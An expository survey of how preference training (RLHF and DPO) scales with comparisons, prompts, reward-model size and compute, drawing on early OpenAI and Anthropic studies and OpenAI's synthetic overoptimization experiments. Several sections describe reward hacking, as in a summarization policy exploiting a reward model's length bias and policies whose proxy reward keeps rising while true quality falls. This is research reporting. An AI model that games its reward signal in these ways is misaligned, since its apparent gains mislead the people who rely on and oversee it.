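# Returns to more preference data, prompts and training compute in RLHF and direct preference optimization

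## What is scaled in preference training, and how returns are measured

A large language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. It can then continue almost any passage, but its continuations are not reliably the answers people want. Preference training is a later stage that addresses this problem. Developers show people two responses to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and adjust the model to make responses of that kind more probable. Two methods are widely used. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a separate model to score responses, then trains the language model to produce responses that score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the recorded choices.

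RLHF and direct preference optimization both use labellers' time, prompts and compute. Researchers have found that models improve fairly predictably in pretraining as the amount of text and model size increase. The returns to preference training are harder to determine, partly because "more data" and "more compute" can each mean several things.

### The RLHF pipeline

OpenAI developed the method in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which applied it to summarizing Reddit posts. Later studies usually follow the version in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

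The team first trained GPT-3 to imitate example responses that labellers had written, using about 13,000 prompts. This supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produced the SFT model, which is the starting point for the policy, the language model trained in the later steps.

Labellers then ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A comparison is one prompt with two responses and a label marking the preferred one, so a ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 comparisons, or 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. The 2019 study had asked labellers to pick the best of four responses because reading a prompt takes time, and showing more responses per prompt spreads that time across them.

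The comparisons train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from an SFT model by replacing its last layer. The usual assumption about how scores relate to choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w the preferred response, y_l the other one, and r the score. Equal scores mean an even chance of either choice. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the labeller picks the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, by minimizing

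$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where D is the set of comparisons, 𝔼 the average over it, and φ the parameters of the reward model. Only differences between scores enter the loss. A reward therefore has no natural zero, and researchers have to fix one. Stiennon and colleagues set the average score of the human-written summaries to zero.

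In the last step the policy trains against the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 further prompts, with no human labels at all. The policy generates a response to each prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_\pi,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

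In this expression, D_π is the set of policy-training prompts, and π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the policy, with parameters θ, gives response y to prompt x. The reference π_ref is normally the SFT model. The KL divergence, D_KL, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference by averaging log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for this divergence. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of response and keeps its responses close to the text in the reward model's training data, where the reward model's scores are most trustworthy.

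This step often uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each update and uses an extra network to estimate the expected reward. A variant, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), drops that network and judges each response against others sampled for the same prompt. Developers can also repeat the loop, collecting new comparisons of the updated policy's responses. This is online feedback, unlike offline feedback, which they collect once from the starting policy.

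### Direct preference optimization

DPO reaches the same objective by a shortcut, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived in a few lines. For any reward r, the policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective is

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

That is, it multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor that grows with the reward, and then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response and too expensive to compute. But the equation also runs backwards, and gives the reward in terms of the policy:

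$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The awkward term is the same in both, so it cancels, and the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\Big]$$

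The symbols keep their meaning, but β now has a different role. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes it as a scale on the margin between the two responses, whereas in RLHF it was the coefficient of the penalty. There is no separate KL term, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the constraint is implicit in the division by π_ref.

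Rafailov and colleagues showed that the gradient of this loss gives each comparison a weight, which is large when the policy's implied rewards put the two responses in the wrong order and small when they put them in the right order by a wide margin. Adding more comparisons of a kind the policy already gets right by a wide margin will therefore hardly change it.

### What "more" can mean

Developers can scale seven quantities in preference training, but only five apply to DPO because it trains no separate reward model and samples no new responses during training.

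| Input | What grows | Main cost | Present in DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled comparisons | Pairs of responses with a recorded preference | Labellers' time | Yes |
| Distinct prompts | Different requests among the labelled data | Finding or writing them | Yes |
| Responses per prompt | Samples for each prompt, for labelling or for a policy update | Generation, and labels if people judge them | Yes, for labelling |
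| Policy-training prompts | Unlabelled prompts for the reinforcement-learning step | Generation and scoring | No |
| Training steps | Updates, including repeated passes over the same data | Computing time | Yes |
| Policy size | Parameters of the language model | Computing time, in training and in use | Yes |
| Reward model size | Parameters of the scoring model | Computing time | No |

These quantities are easy to confuse, especially responses per prompt, which covers two different operations. More responses require more human judgements at the labelling stage, but during a policy update they require more scores from the reward model and no human work. When Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) raised the number from 1 to 16 during policy training in *Does RLHF Scale?*, they enlarged the batch in proportion, so the number of update steps stayed the same while the computation per step grew.

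The number of training steps and the amount of data can also be scaled separately. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that a reward model trained for four passes over one dataset did no better than one trained for a single pass, but a single pass over four times as much data helped substantially.

The number of prompts can vary a great deal inside a dataset of fixed size. Take 40,000 labelled responses:

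| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Labelled responses | Possible comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | 40,000 | 780,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 40,000 | 60,000 |

The two sets contain the same number of responses, but the narrower one yields thirteen times as many possible comparisons from a tenth of the prompts. Most of the extra comparisons are repetition, since each response appears in 39 different pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons from their rankings into one pool, a single pass made the reward model overfit, meaning that it fitted the training pairs at the expense of new ones. They fixed this by keeping all the comparisons from each prompt together in a single batch element. A reported number of comparisons is therefore of little use without the number of prompts they came from.

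A fair comparison between using more questions and collecting more solutions per question has to hold the total number of labelled responses fixed. Hou and colleagues had 11,000 mathematics questions for training a reward model. Either five solutions to every question or forty solutions to an eighth of the questions would give 55,000 labelled responses.

### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model without training the policy. It draws N responses from a fixed policy and keeps the one with the highest score. This takes N times as much compute per answer, but it is simple, and researchers often use it to test how good a reward model is before they start reinforcement learning.

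Choosing the best of N changes the distribution of responses, so this method too has a KL divergence from its starting point. Stiennon and colleagues gave the formula

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

with natural logarithms, so that the unit is the nat. A short argument explains where it comes from. Rank all possible responses by reward and write u for the position of a response on a scale from 0 to 1. A random response has u spread evenly over that scale. The best of N has density N·u^(N−1), which is therefore also the ratio between the new probability and the old one. The logarithm of the ratio is log N + (N−1) log u. For the best of N draws, log u averages −1/N, and the formula follows.

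For N = 1,000, subtracting the fraction (0.999) from the logarithm (6.908) gives about 5.9 nats. For N = 4, the result is 0.64 nats. Gao and colleagues went as far as N = 60,000, which gives about 10 nats. This takes sixty times as many samples as N = 1,000 but adds only about four nats.

The argument assumes that no two draws are identical. Without this assumption, the formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024). In their counterexample, a model with two equally likely outputs, the true divergence stays below log 2 (about 0.69 nats) however large N becomes, while the formula grows without limit. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to a wider class of models. The correction can matter for one-word answers but is usually negligible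 for long responses. If no single response has a probability above one in a billion, the error at N = 1,000 is at most 0.002 nats.

Beirami and colleagues also proved that, when the reward model itself is the judge, the best of N samples beats a single fresh draw at most N/(N+1) of the time, which is 80% for N = 4. A few more samples can add very little to that win rate, however good the reward model is.

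KL divergence is a sound measure of progress within one method but a poor way to compare methods. Stiennon and colleagues found that, at equal average reward, policies trained with PPO produced summaries of about the same quality as best-of-N but had a higher KL divergence from the SFT model.

### Yardsticks

The experiments measure success in three main ways. Gold reward, used in synthetic experiments, is the score a large reward model gives the policy's responses. The large model stands in for people, so its score is treated as the truth and its labels are used to train a smaller proxy reward model. Win rate is the share of cases in which judges prefer the policy's response to that of a fixed opponent, such as the 175-billion-parameter SFT model that Ouyang and colleagues used. Benchmark accuracy is the share of questions with known answers that the policy gets right, for instance in the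 MATH collection of mathematics problems.

Win rates against different opponents are not comparable, and a gold reward is only as reliable as the model that produces it. Many studies also report a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons. This accuracy does not directly measure the policy, and its practical ceiling is well below 100% because people disagree. The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

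### Slower gains, plateaus and declines

A return curve can slow, plateau or decline, and each pattern calls for a different decision. When gains slow, each added unit still helps, but less than the one before it. On a plateau, adding more of the input brings no measurable gain. In a decline, adding more makes the result worse. Stiennon and colleagues found a decline, known as overoptimization, when they optimized policies harder and harder against one reward model. Labellers' preference for the policies' summaries rose at first and then fell.

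People confuse slower gains with plateaus, largely because of the choice of axis. The same team trained reward models on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons and found that each doubling raised accuracy by about 1.1%. Going from 8,000 to 16,000 took 8,000 new comparisons, while going from 32,000 to 64,000 took 32,000 for the same gain. On a linear axis, such a curve rises and then seems to flatten. On a logarithmic axis, where every doubling takes up the same width, it is a straight line. Someone paying per label should use the linear plot, but checking whether the method has stopped improving requires the logarithmic one, since a true plateau is flat on both.

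Whether a gain can be detected also depends on the test. Ouyang and colleagues reported a main win rate of 85%, plus or minus 3 points, so a one-point improvement would fall within the margin of error. The choice of measure can change the shape of the returns curve. When Hou and colleagues trained a policy, the reward kept rising after accuracy on mathematics and programming benchmarks had nearly stopped improving.

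### Four open questions

How early do the gains level off as comparisons, prompts or steps increase, and do they stop or only slow down? For the same amount of labelling, do varied prompts help more than sheer volume? Do larger policies, which start from a higher level, gain more or less from the same feedback? How much does the reward model limit the gains, given that its errors affect everything the policy learns from it? In DPO the policy is its own reward model, so any limit has to come from the comparisons or the policy itself.

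## Human comparisons in the first OpenAI and Anthropic studies, 2020–2022

The first measurements of returns came from three projects that mainly set out to show that preference training worked. Stiennon and colleagues published their summarization study in 2020. Ouyang and colleagues followed in March 2022 with InstructGPT, using prompts mostly from OpenAI's customers. A month later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described a conversational assistant that Anthropic had trained to be helpful and avoid harm. All three teams paid people to judge the responses.

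| | Stiennon and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues | Bai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy sizes (parameters) | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | 1.3, 6 and 175 billion | Seven, from 13 million to 52 billion |
| Reward model | Same size as the policy | 6 billion throughout | Seven sizes, 13 million to 52 billion |
| Human judgements | 64,832 comparisons | Rankings of 4–9 responses to 33,207 prompts | About 162,000 comparisons |
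| Policy-training prompts | About 273,000 posts | 31,144 | 137,000 from the labelled data, 369,000 machine-written |
| Judges | Contractors from Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge | About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale | US crowdworkers, mostly from Mechanical Turk |

The judgement counts in the third row are not directly comparable. OpenAI's rankings for InstructGPT imply between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before the team dropped ties, all from 33,207 prompts. Anthropic's workers talked with a model and chose between two responses at each turn, about four times per conversation. The 162,000 comparisons therefore come from roughly 40,000 conversations, and successive prompts within a conversation share much of their text.

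About two thirds of the Reddit posts were about relationships, while the InstructGPT prompts covered story writing, brainstorming, question answering, chat and rewriting. OpenAI removed near-duplicates from the InstructGPT prompts and took at most 200 from any one user.

### The judges and their agreement

OpenAI and Anthropic managed their labellers in nearly opposite ways. For the summaries, OpenAI gave labellers paid training, kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and checked their work throughout the project. On one set of comparisons, the labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

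Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons, although taking the majority of three labellers' choices raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Labels given with low confidence were less useful than the others, but removing them made the reward model worse. Leaving out the labellers who agreed least with the researchers did not help either.

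Anthropic chose its workers for the quality and variety of their writing, and did not screen them for agreement. At the time, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. The crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues called poor. They hoped that varied data from many lightly checked judgements would be as good value for money as a smaller, heavily checked set. The agreement rates do not show whether it was, partly because open conversation is harder to judge than a two-sentence summary.

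### Reward model accuracy

The summarization study by Stiennon and colleagues has the clearest numbers on scaling. They trained seven reward models, ranging from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. Each doubling of the training data added about 1.1% to reward model accuracy, and each doubling of model size added about 1.8%.

If these are percentage points, the eightfold increase in labels, from 8,000 to 64,000, added a little over 3 points, and the eightyfold increase in reward model size, just over six doublings, added about 11. Doubling the model's size had about the same effect as 1.6 doublings of the data, or roughly three times as many comparisons. At least within that range, enlarging the model was the easier way to improve it for anyone short of labellers.

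The larger reward model also agreed with labellers more often on summaries of news articles, which the team had not used to train either model. The 6.7-billion-parameter model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time and the 1.3-billion-parameter model 62.4%, while labellers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time.

Bai and colleagues found a similar shape over a much wider range of sizes. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons and with the logarithm of model size. Each reward model went through the comparisons once, at a fixed learning rate, so they used its accuracy partway through to estimate its accuracy on a smaller dataset instead of training a separate model for each amount of data. The trends were cleaner for helpfulness or harmlessness alone than for the two mixed. They found more complicated patterns in some other data, including OpenAI's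 summary comparisons, so the slopes of 1.1 and 1.8 are better read as averages from one study than as constants.

The InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, almost exactly the rate at which those labellers agreed with one another (72.6%). This does not show that the models were close to the best possible accuracy, because a model can match a labeller's choices more often than two labellers match each other's. If a share p of labellers prefers the more popular response in a given pair, two labellers picked at random agree with probability p² + (1−p)², while a model that always picks the popular response matches a random labeller with probability p. If every pair is equally hard, 72.6% agreement implies that p, and therefore the best possible accuracy, is about 84%. If labellers are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split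 on the rest, the best possible accuracy is 72.6%. The true value lies somewhere between these two figures and cannot be determined from the published agreement rate alone.

The reward models were somewhat less accurate at predicting the preferences of labellers whose comparisons were not in the training data. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and accuracy fell to 69.6%. More comparisons from the same few labellers would not necessarily close that gap.

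### Why InstructGPT used one small reward model

Ouyang and colleagues used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model for every policy, including the one with 175 billion parameters, although they saw that 175-billion-parameter reward models could reach a lower error on held-out comparisons. The summarization study's findings about size had also seemed to support using a larger reward model.

OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead of a 175-billion one for two reasons. Training was less stable at the larger size, and the reward model also supplied the starting weights for PPO's value function. The smaller model also reduced the computing resources needed for PPO, which uses the policy, a frozen copy of its starting point, the reward model and the value function together. For the largest policy, these four networks total about 362 billion parameters with the 6-billion reward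 model, and 700 billion if all are full size.

In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter reward models trained stably over a wide range of learning rates and led to equally strong policies. This is an early hint that a more accurate reward model need not produce a better policy, though the team gave no figures. Keeping the reward model fixed also made it easier to see the effect of policy size.

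### How far a policy can follow the reward

Accuracy on held-out comparisons measures how well a reward model judges the kind of responses people have already labelled. Reinforcement learning moves the policy towards responses that the reward model rates unusually highly, where its errors matter most. Stiennon and colleagues observed overoptimization: as they optimized further against the reward model, its scores eventually became negatively correlated with labellers' preferences.

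"Learning to summarize from human feedback" reports that its 6.7-billion-parameter reward model was biased against shorter summaries. Labellers made small edits to improve summaries, and some of these edits shortened them. Other people preferred the shorter, improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A policy can exploit such a bias by writing longer summaries. The trained policies did write longer summaries, and length explained about a third of the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's advantage over its supervised counterpart.

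Checking for such failures with people is slow, so Bai and colleagues used a second reward model instead. They split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained the policy against one (the train model) and used the other (the test model) only to score the policy's responses. The two scores rose together early in training, but after about 150,000 training samples the train model's score was higher. The gap is a sign of overfitting, since part of the policy's apparent progress came from peculiarities of the train model's half of the data.

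Larger reward models were more robust in this test. When the team trained each policy against a reward model of its own size, the policies with small reward models eventually scored badly under the 52-billion-parameter one. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that a 6-billion-parameter reward model was good enough for a far larger policy. The two results may be compatible, because a weak reward model does most of its damage late in training and OpenAI's preliminary runs may have stopped before that point. The split test also can't detect a bias that both halves of the data share, such as a preference for longer responses, because both reward models will learn it and no gap will appear between their scores.

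### Reward and the square root of KL

Bai and colleagues found that, during much of training, the reward rose almost linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Doubling the gain in reward therefore required about four times the KL divergence.

Their explanation treats training as a small adjustment. Write the new policy as π = π₀(1 + εh), where π₀ is the starting policy, h is positive for responses that become more probable and negative for the others, and ε is small. The KL divergence then grows with the square of ε and the reward with ε itself:

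$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(h), \qquad \Delta r = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{Cov}(r,h)$$

Eliminating ε gives

$$\Delta r \approx \rho\,\sigma_r\,\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

where σ_r is the standard deviation of the reward across the starting policy's responses and ρ is the correlation between r and h. On this account, a policy gains most per unit of distance when its initial responses vary widely in quality and training shifts probability in line with the reward.

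The adjustment may not be small. Training runs often reached a KL of tens of nats, whereas choosing the best of 60,000 samples gives a KL of only about 10. But the same law can hold at large KL for a different reason. If the rewards of the starting policy's responses follow a normal distribution, the best policy available at each KL follows the law exactly, with ρ equal to 1.

The relation concerns the reward model's score, which is useful only to the extent that it predicts human choices. Within the range of scores covered by the labelled data, reward models trained on helpfulness alone predicted fairly accurately how often crowdworkers would prefer one response to another. At higher scores the predictions were less accurate, and crowdworkers preferred the later policies to the starting one by less than the reward model predicted. Gao, Schulman and Hilton later fitted curves to the point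 where true quality starts to fall.

### Which comparisons and prompts helped

As responses improve, they become harder to rank. Anthropic's last reward model was right on 74% of held-out comparisons between responses from the initial model, which had no preference training. It was right on 70% when the responses were the best of several samples (usually 16), and on 67% when they came from policies already trained with RLHF. Bai and colleagues therefore expected diminishing returns from further training against a fixed reward model, so they retrained the reward model and the policy about once a week, using new comparisons of the latest policies' responses.

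They tested this by training two 52-billion-parameter policies, each against a reward model built from about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons. The first policy's comparisons were all of responses from the initial model, while the second's were drawn equally from the three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so at that size the source of the comparisons mattered, not just their number. This inference is a little weaker because the workers had probably become better at the job by the time they judged the later responses, and their prompts may have changed too.

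Evidence on prompt variety is more indirect, and the most striking result comes from supervised training. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. With FLAN, the reward model's score levelled off after 400,000 examples. Labellers rated both resulting models slightly below the SFT model, which had learned from about 13,000 prompts. The team attributed this partly to a lack of variety in the public collections. They also noted that the collections favour tasks with easily checked answers, whereas customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and ideas. The result could therefore reflect how relevant the examples were to customers' requests, as well as how varied they were.

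Prompts for policy training were easy to produce. Anthropic generated 369,000 by showing a language model about ten good human requests at a time and having it write more. Policies learned about as efficiently from these prompts as from the workers' own, and the team combined the two for variety.

### Large and small policies

Preference training could make up for a large difference in model size. In 61% of comparisons, labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter summarization policy's summaries to those written by Reddit users. The figure for a supervised model ten times as large was 43%. Labellers also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Both results compare a small model with preference training to a large one without it, so they don't show whether a larger policy gains more from the same feedback.

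Bai and colleagues trained policies of different sizes against the same reward model and plotted reward against the square root of the KL divergence. Larger policies started with higher reward, but the lines were roughly parallel, so policies of different sizes gained about the same reward for the same increase in the square root of KL. If this held in general, a developer could train a small policy and use its line to predict the result for a large one.

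The effect of RLHF on standard benchmarks depended on model size. Averaged over seven tests of knowledge, common sense and text completion, accuracy fell in small models after RLHF, a loss known as an alignment tax. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models gained accuracy when they answered without worked examples in the prompt, and held steady when they had a few. RLHF also lowered the programming scores of small code models and raised those of large ones, even though the preference data contained very little code. The gain was modest, and giving the original code model a well-chosen prompt did slightly better.

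Model size may not be the only cause. Almost all the labelled responses came from 52-billion-parameter models, so the reward models were scoring unfamiliar text when the policy was small. The team also listed the options in multiple-choice questions, a format that favours large models. InstructGPT's scores initially fell on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation. OpenAI reduced those losses by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, with eight pretraining examples for every response the policy generated.

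### What the three studies left entangled

In the summarization study, the policy, reward model and value function were always the same size. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy may therefore have beaten the 1.3-billion-parameter one because of its own size or because of its larger reward model. Later versions of the reward model do not separate these effects, because each combined more labels, labels from newer policies and improved training settings. InstructGPT isolated the effect of policy size by using the same reward model throughout, so its main results cannot show what a better reward model would have added. Anthropic varied both the policy and the reward model, but it used other reward models to score most of those runs, and its smallest policies were paired with reward models trained on the output of much larger policies.

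The effects of label count and prompt variety were equally hard to separate. A larger sample of the Reddit comparisons would ordinarily cover more posts, and a larger sample of Anthropic's data included more conversations. The gain from doubling the data therefore reflects both extra judgements and new prompts.

Newer models have replaced all of these, and the exact percentages from the early studies are now mostly of historical interest. Later researchers studied the confounded quantities separately. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used synthetic labels and varied reward model size, data and policy size one at a time. Hou and colleagues changed the number of prompts while holding the number of labelled responses fixed, and other teams paired policies with larger and smaller reward models.

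## Reward model size, data and policy size in OpenAI's synthetic-label experiment

Separating the effects of reward model size, data and policy size takes many training runs, and having people judge every run would have cost too much. Gao and colleagues therefore used synthetic labels from a gold reward model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and used the gold model's scores to check whether the responses had improved.

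### The design

The prompts came from the InstructGPT project and the models from the GPT-3 series. Most experiments used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, and one set compared it with a policy of 6 billion. Both started as SFT models. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of the policy's responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The team trained the proxy reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The team excluded two even smaller ones, which did little better than chance.

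Each experiment changed one thing:

| Varied | Range | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy size | 3 million to 3 billion | 1.2-billion policy, 90,000 comparisons |
| Number of comparisons | Up to 90,000 | 12-million proxy (best-of-N runs covered every proxy size) |
| Policy size | 1.2 and 6 billion | 12-million proxy, then a 3-billion one |
| KL penalty | Zero and several positive values | 1.2-billion policy and proxy |

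The team optimized against the proxies with PPO and best-of-N sampling. They set the KL penalty to zero in every PPO run except those used to study the penalty. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one.

One of the prompts is a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 samples, a 12-million-parameter proxy gave its highest score, 0.23, to "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, the highest proxy score was 0.90, for a muddled answer about a tornado with a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, the proxy scored a pothole highest, and its gold score was 0.55. Results for single prompts are this erratic, and regular curves appear only in averages over many prompts. The gold model also scored the pothole higher than the sponge, the riddle's usual answer, so its scores count as the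 truth only because the experiment defines them that way.

### Two fitted curves

Bai and colleagues had found that the reward model's own score rises almost in a straight line with the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues wrote d for that square root and found that the gold reward R starts by rising too, but then bends downwards. The bend has a different shape for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

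Each method has its own α and β, which the team fitted to the data. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient or the β in the DPO loss. If β were zero, both formulas would give the straight line R = αd, and a larger β bends the curve down sooner.

The peak lies where the slope is zero. For best-of-N, the slope is α − 2βd, so

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

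For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so

$$d^* = \exp\!\Big(\frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1\Big), \qquad R(d^*) = \beta\, d^*$$

(The paper labels a chart of maximum best-of-N scores α/2β, but that expression gives the position of the peak, not its height.)

The next table uses illustrative coefficients, not values from the experiment, to show what happens when β falls by a fifth and α stays the same.

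| Method | α | β | d at the peak | KL at the peak (nats) | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 1 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| Best-of-N | 1 | 0.20 | 2.50 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| RL | 1 | 0.40 | 4.48 | 20.1 | 1.79 |
| RL | 1 | 0.32 | 8.37 | 70.1 | 2.68 |

With best-of-N, the smaller β makes the peak 25% higher, but reaching it takes about 1,400 samples per prompt instead of about 147. With reinforcement learning, the same change nearly doubles the distance to the peak and raises the peak by half, because β appears in an exponent.

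The formulas also give the distance at which all the gains are lost. In the first best-of-N row, this is d = 4, or 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples per prompt. In reinforcement learning, it is always about 2.7 times the peak distance, which a long run can reach. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post from earlier in 2022, put the start of the decline at around 10 nats for reinforcement learning in settings such as summarization.

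For PPO without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root, d, is roughly proportional to the number of steps. The RL curve therefore shows approximately the return to longer training. Extra steps help less and less, and eventually do harm.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 samples, and the formula predicted the new results well. They did not test the RL formula this way, although they did fit it to the early part of each run and compare its predictions with the rest. The RL formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it must be wrong very close to the starting policy. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this but made the extrapolations considerably worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization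 in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the same RL formula to DPO and related methods.

Like Stiennon and colleagues, the team found that reinforcement learning requires a larger KL divergence from the starting policy than best-of-N for the same improvement. This is partly because best-of-N only selects among the starting policy's own responses, while each PPO step builds on the last. When the team plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had the larger gap between the two rewards at first but later reached a higher gold reward.

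### What a larger reward model buys

With the policy and the data fixed, larger proxies led to higher gold rewards. In the best-of-N runs, both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. In the RL runs, a single value of α fitted every size, and only β changed, falling as the proxies grew.

Because α is constant, the formula gives the same gold reward for every proxy at d = 1, where the logarithm is zero, and the curves separate only after that. A larger reward model will therefore bring little benefit if training stops early, and more as training continues. This may be why a 6-billion-parameter reward model was good enough for a much larger policy in OpenAI's preliminary InstructGPT runs.

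The proxy's score kept rising while the gold reward fell, so it is little help in detecting the gold reward's peak. The rise was roughly linear at high KL, but the team could not find a formula that predicted the proxy score well.

Reward model size probably helped somewhat less than these curves suggest. In the conference version of the paper, Gao and colleagues added that the synthetic method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the size of the gold model. The largest proxy was half as large as the gold model and had the same architecture, so the two may well share mistakes. A policy that exploits a shared mistake scores well on both, though people might rate its responses lower. Part of the fall in β could therefore come from proxies becoming more like the gold model without predicting human preferences any better.

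### The first 2,000 comparisons

A reward model that guesses at random has a loss of log 2, or about 0.693. Proxies of every size stayed close to that loss when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and optimizing against them hardly improved the gold reward. Above that number, every proxy improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

One possible explanation was that 2,000 comparisons allow too few updates. The team trained in batches of 64, so a single pass over 2,000 comparisons is only about 31 updates. They tested this by training for four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons, which gives as many updates as one pass over 8,000. The results are averages across proxy sizes:

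| Training data | Passes | Updates | Loss on held-out comparisons | Improvement on guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons | 1 | 31 | 0.686 | 0.007 |
| 2,000 comparisons | 4 | 125 | 0.684 | 0.009 |
| 8,000 comparisons | 1 | 125 | 0.655 | 0.038 |

The extra passes over the same data barely changed the loss, while four times as much data made its improvement over random guessing more than five times as large. Only the additional data raised the gold reward, so the proxy reward models had been limited by the amount of data rather than by computing time.

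The first 2,000 labels had almost no benefit until more were added, whereas the usual pattern of diminishing returns would make the first labels the most valuable. Stiennon and colleagues could not have seen this in their summarization study, because their smallest dataset had 8,000 comparisons. The exact threshold probably depends on the setup. The synthetic labels had no noise, and human labels would presumably raise it. Larger proxies needed about as many comparisons as smaller ones before they began to improve, which contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings. Gao and colleagues thought this similarity might be an artefact of the experiment.

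More data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but α and β did not follow a clean trend as the dataset grew, so the team had no formula for the value of additional comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) later proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*.

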